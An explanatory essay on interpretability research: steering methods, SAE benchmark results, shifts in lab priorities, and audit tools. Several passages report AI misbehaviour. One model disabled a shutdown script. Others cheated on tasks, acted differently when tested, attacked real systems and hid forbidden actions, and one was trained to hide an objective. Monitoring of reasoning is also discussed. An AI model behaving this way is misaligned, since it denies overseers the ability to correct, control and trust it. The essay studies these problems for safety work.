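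Most of the steering methods change an activation *x* by adding a direction *d* to it:

new activation = *x* + α*d*,

where α is the strength. They differ in how they find *d*. The difference-in-means method takes the average activation for passages that contain the concept and subtracts the average for passages that don't. An SAE already has a direction for each of its features.

A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single zero makes the combined score zero, as when an answer is about the bridge but ignores the question.

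| Method | Detection (AUC, 0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
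| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | Not tested |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on steering. Difference in means also outperformed SAEs on both detection and steering, using 144 examples per concept that cost less than a cent to generate. The probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, so the better tool depends on the task, even with the same models and concepts.

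Part of the problem was that the automatic labels for SAE features often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. When they used examples to choose the feature, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but that was still barely better than counting words, and steering didn't improve.

Prompting was by far the best way to steer the model, but it doesn't explain how the model works. The steering result still matters for explanation, because if turning up a "baseball" feature doesn't make the model write about baseball, the feature's label may be wrong. The poor score for integrated gradients is weaker evidence about its value for explanation, because Wu and colleagues used it to detect concepts, whereas people normally use it to find the words that influenced an answer.

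Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, discarded rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. With tags from several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

This shows that some SAE features do what their labels suggest, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so an SAE may lack a good feature for the concept a user cares about. They also took LoRA's score from the earlier benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting did better with the simpler tags, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a kind of "controlled damage" that is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm a feature's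 label.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of features, and this accuracy improved. But Nanda and colleagues write that they didn't know what the improvement meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. They gave SAEs a lower priority, although they still consider them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

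The team gives several reasons for its wider change, which it announced in December 2025. Its members were disappointed with progress, including their own, towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning. The models had also started to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as cheating on tasks or acting differently during tests.

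The researchers now choose a long-term goal and a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

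Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues point out that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change for partly different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and was finding it more practical to translate the model's activations into text.

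Lindsey also describes new demands on the team. Claude and other AI models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Written reasoning was also becoming a less complete record of models' thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

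The method that solved DeepMind's shutdown case may not work as well on newer models. It still makes sense to try the simplest method first, but which simple methods work depends on the model. A team that relied only on reading a model's written reasoning could miss a growing share of problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activations, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

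### A product, an audit and an unknown fault

Choosing by problem works much as before when a company puts a language model into a product with a defined use. The doctor's diagnostic assistant has a user, a task and a measure of success, even if the model behind it has other uses. Designers can interview doctors about what they need and test explanations with them. A bank that used a language model to assess loan files would still have the same duties to applicants. It couldn't copy the model's written reasoning into a refusal notice without checking it, because the notice must give the actual reasons. To check, the bank could change the debt stated in the file and see whether the decision changed, running the model several times because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

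An audit also starts with a question, but the auditor may need access to the network to answer it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's team used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. Subtracting the direction could itself have caused the harmful behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did, but they say researchers need to check.

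In another exercise, researchers trained a model to hide an objective and asked teams to find it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that the team with only ordinary access to the model failed. People who knew the answer later compared eight techniques and found that searching the training data and analysing SAE features worked best. Keyword searches worked only if the auditor knew what to look for. The exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained some obviously suspicious documents.

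A search for unknown faults is harder to fit into a problem-centric method. Chen and colleagues' workflow starts by narrowing "debugging" to a specific fault, which is impossible if nobody knows what the fault is, and estimating an explanation's value with decision theory requires a list of possible facts and actions. Yet Doshi-Velez and Kim see unknown faults as a central reason for explaining a model.

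Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by planting a fault in the model and measuring whether people who don't know about it can find it. But they can plant only faults that somebody has imagined, and a tool that helps people find those may not help them find others.

### Building the tool before finding the use

Defenders of general tools can reply that researchers don't need to start with a use case. They can make activations readable and let other people work out where that helps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did. They released the code, so a bank or a hospital with access to a model's activations could try it on its own problem.

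Natural language autoencoders are better evidence for this reply, because their developers also tested them on a task. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must have carried much of the information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents given the descriptions also did better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data.

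The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description could still contain errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Some errors are acceptable when an auditor wants a lead to investigate, but not when a bank has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

Waiting too long to test a general tool is risky. Researchers improved sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for months before learning what they were good for. Builders can decide later what a tool is for, but they can't show that it helps anyone until somebody tests it on a real problem.

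Researchers still disagree about how long to explore freely before looking for a task that could confirm the results. Nanda and colleagues aim for about two weeks. They describe Lindsey's team as more willing to explore first. Researchers on one project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", worked for a month or two without a clear goal, and then found a direction in the activations that they could test as a defence against jailbreaks. A reader commenting on the DeepMind team's statement objects that even this may be too impatient, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do.
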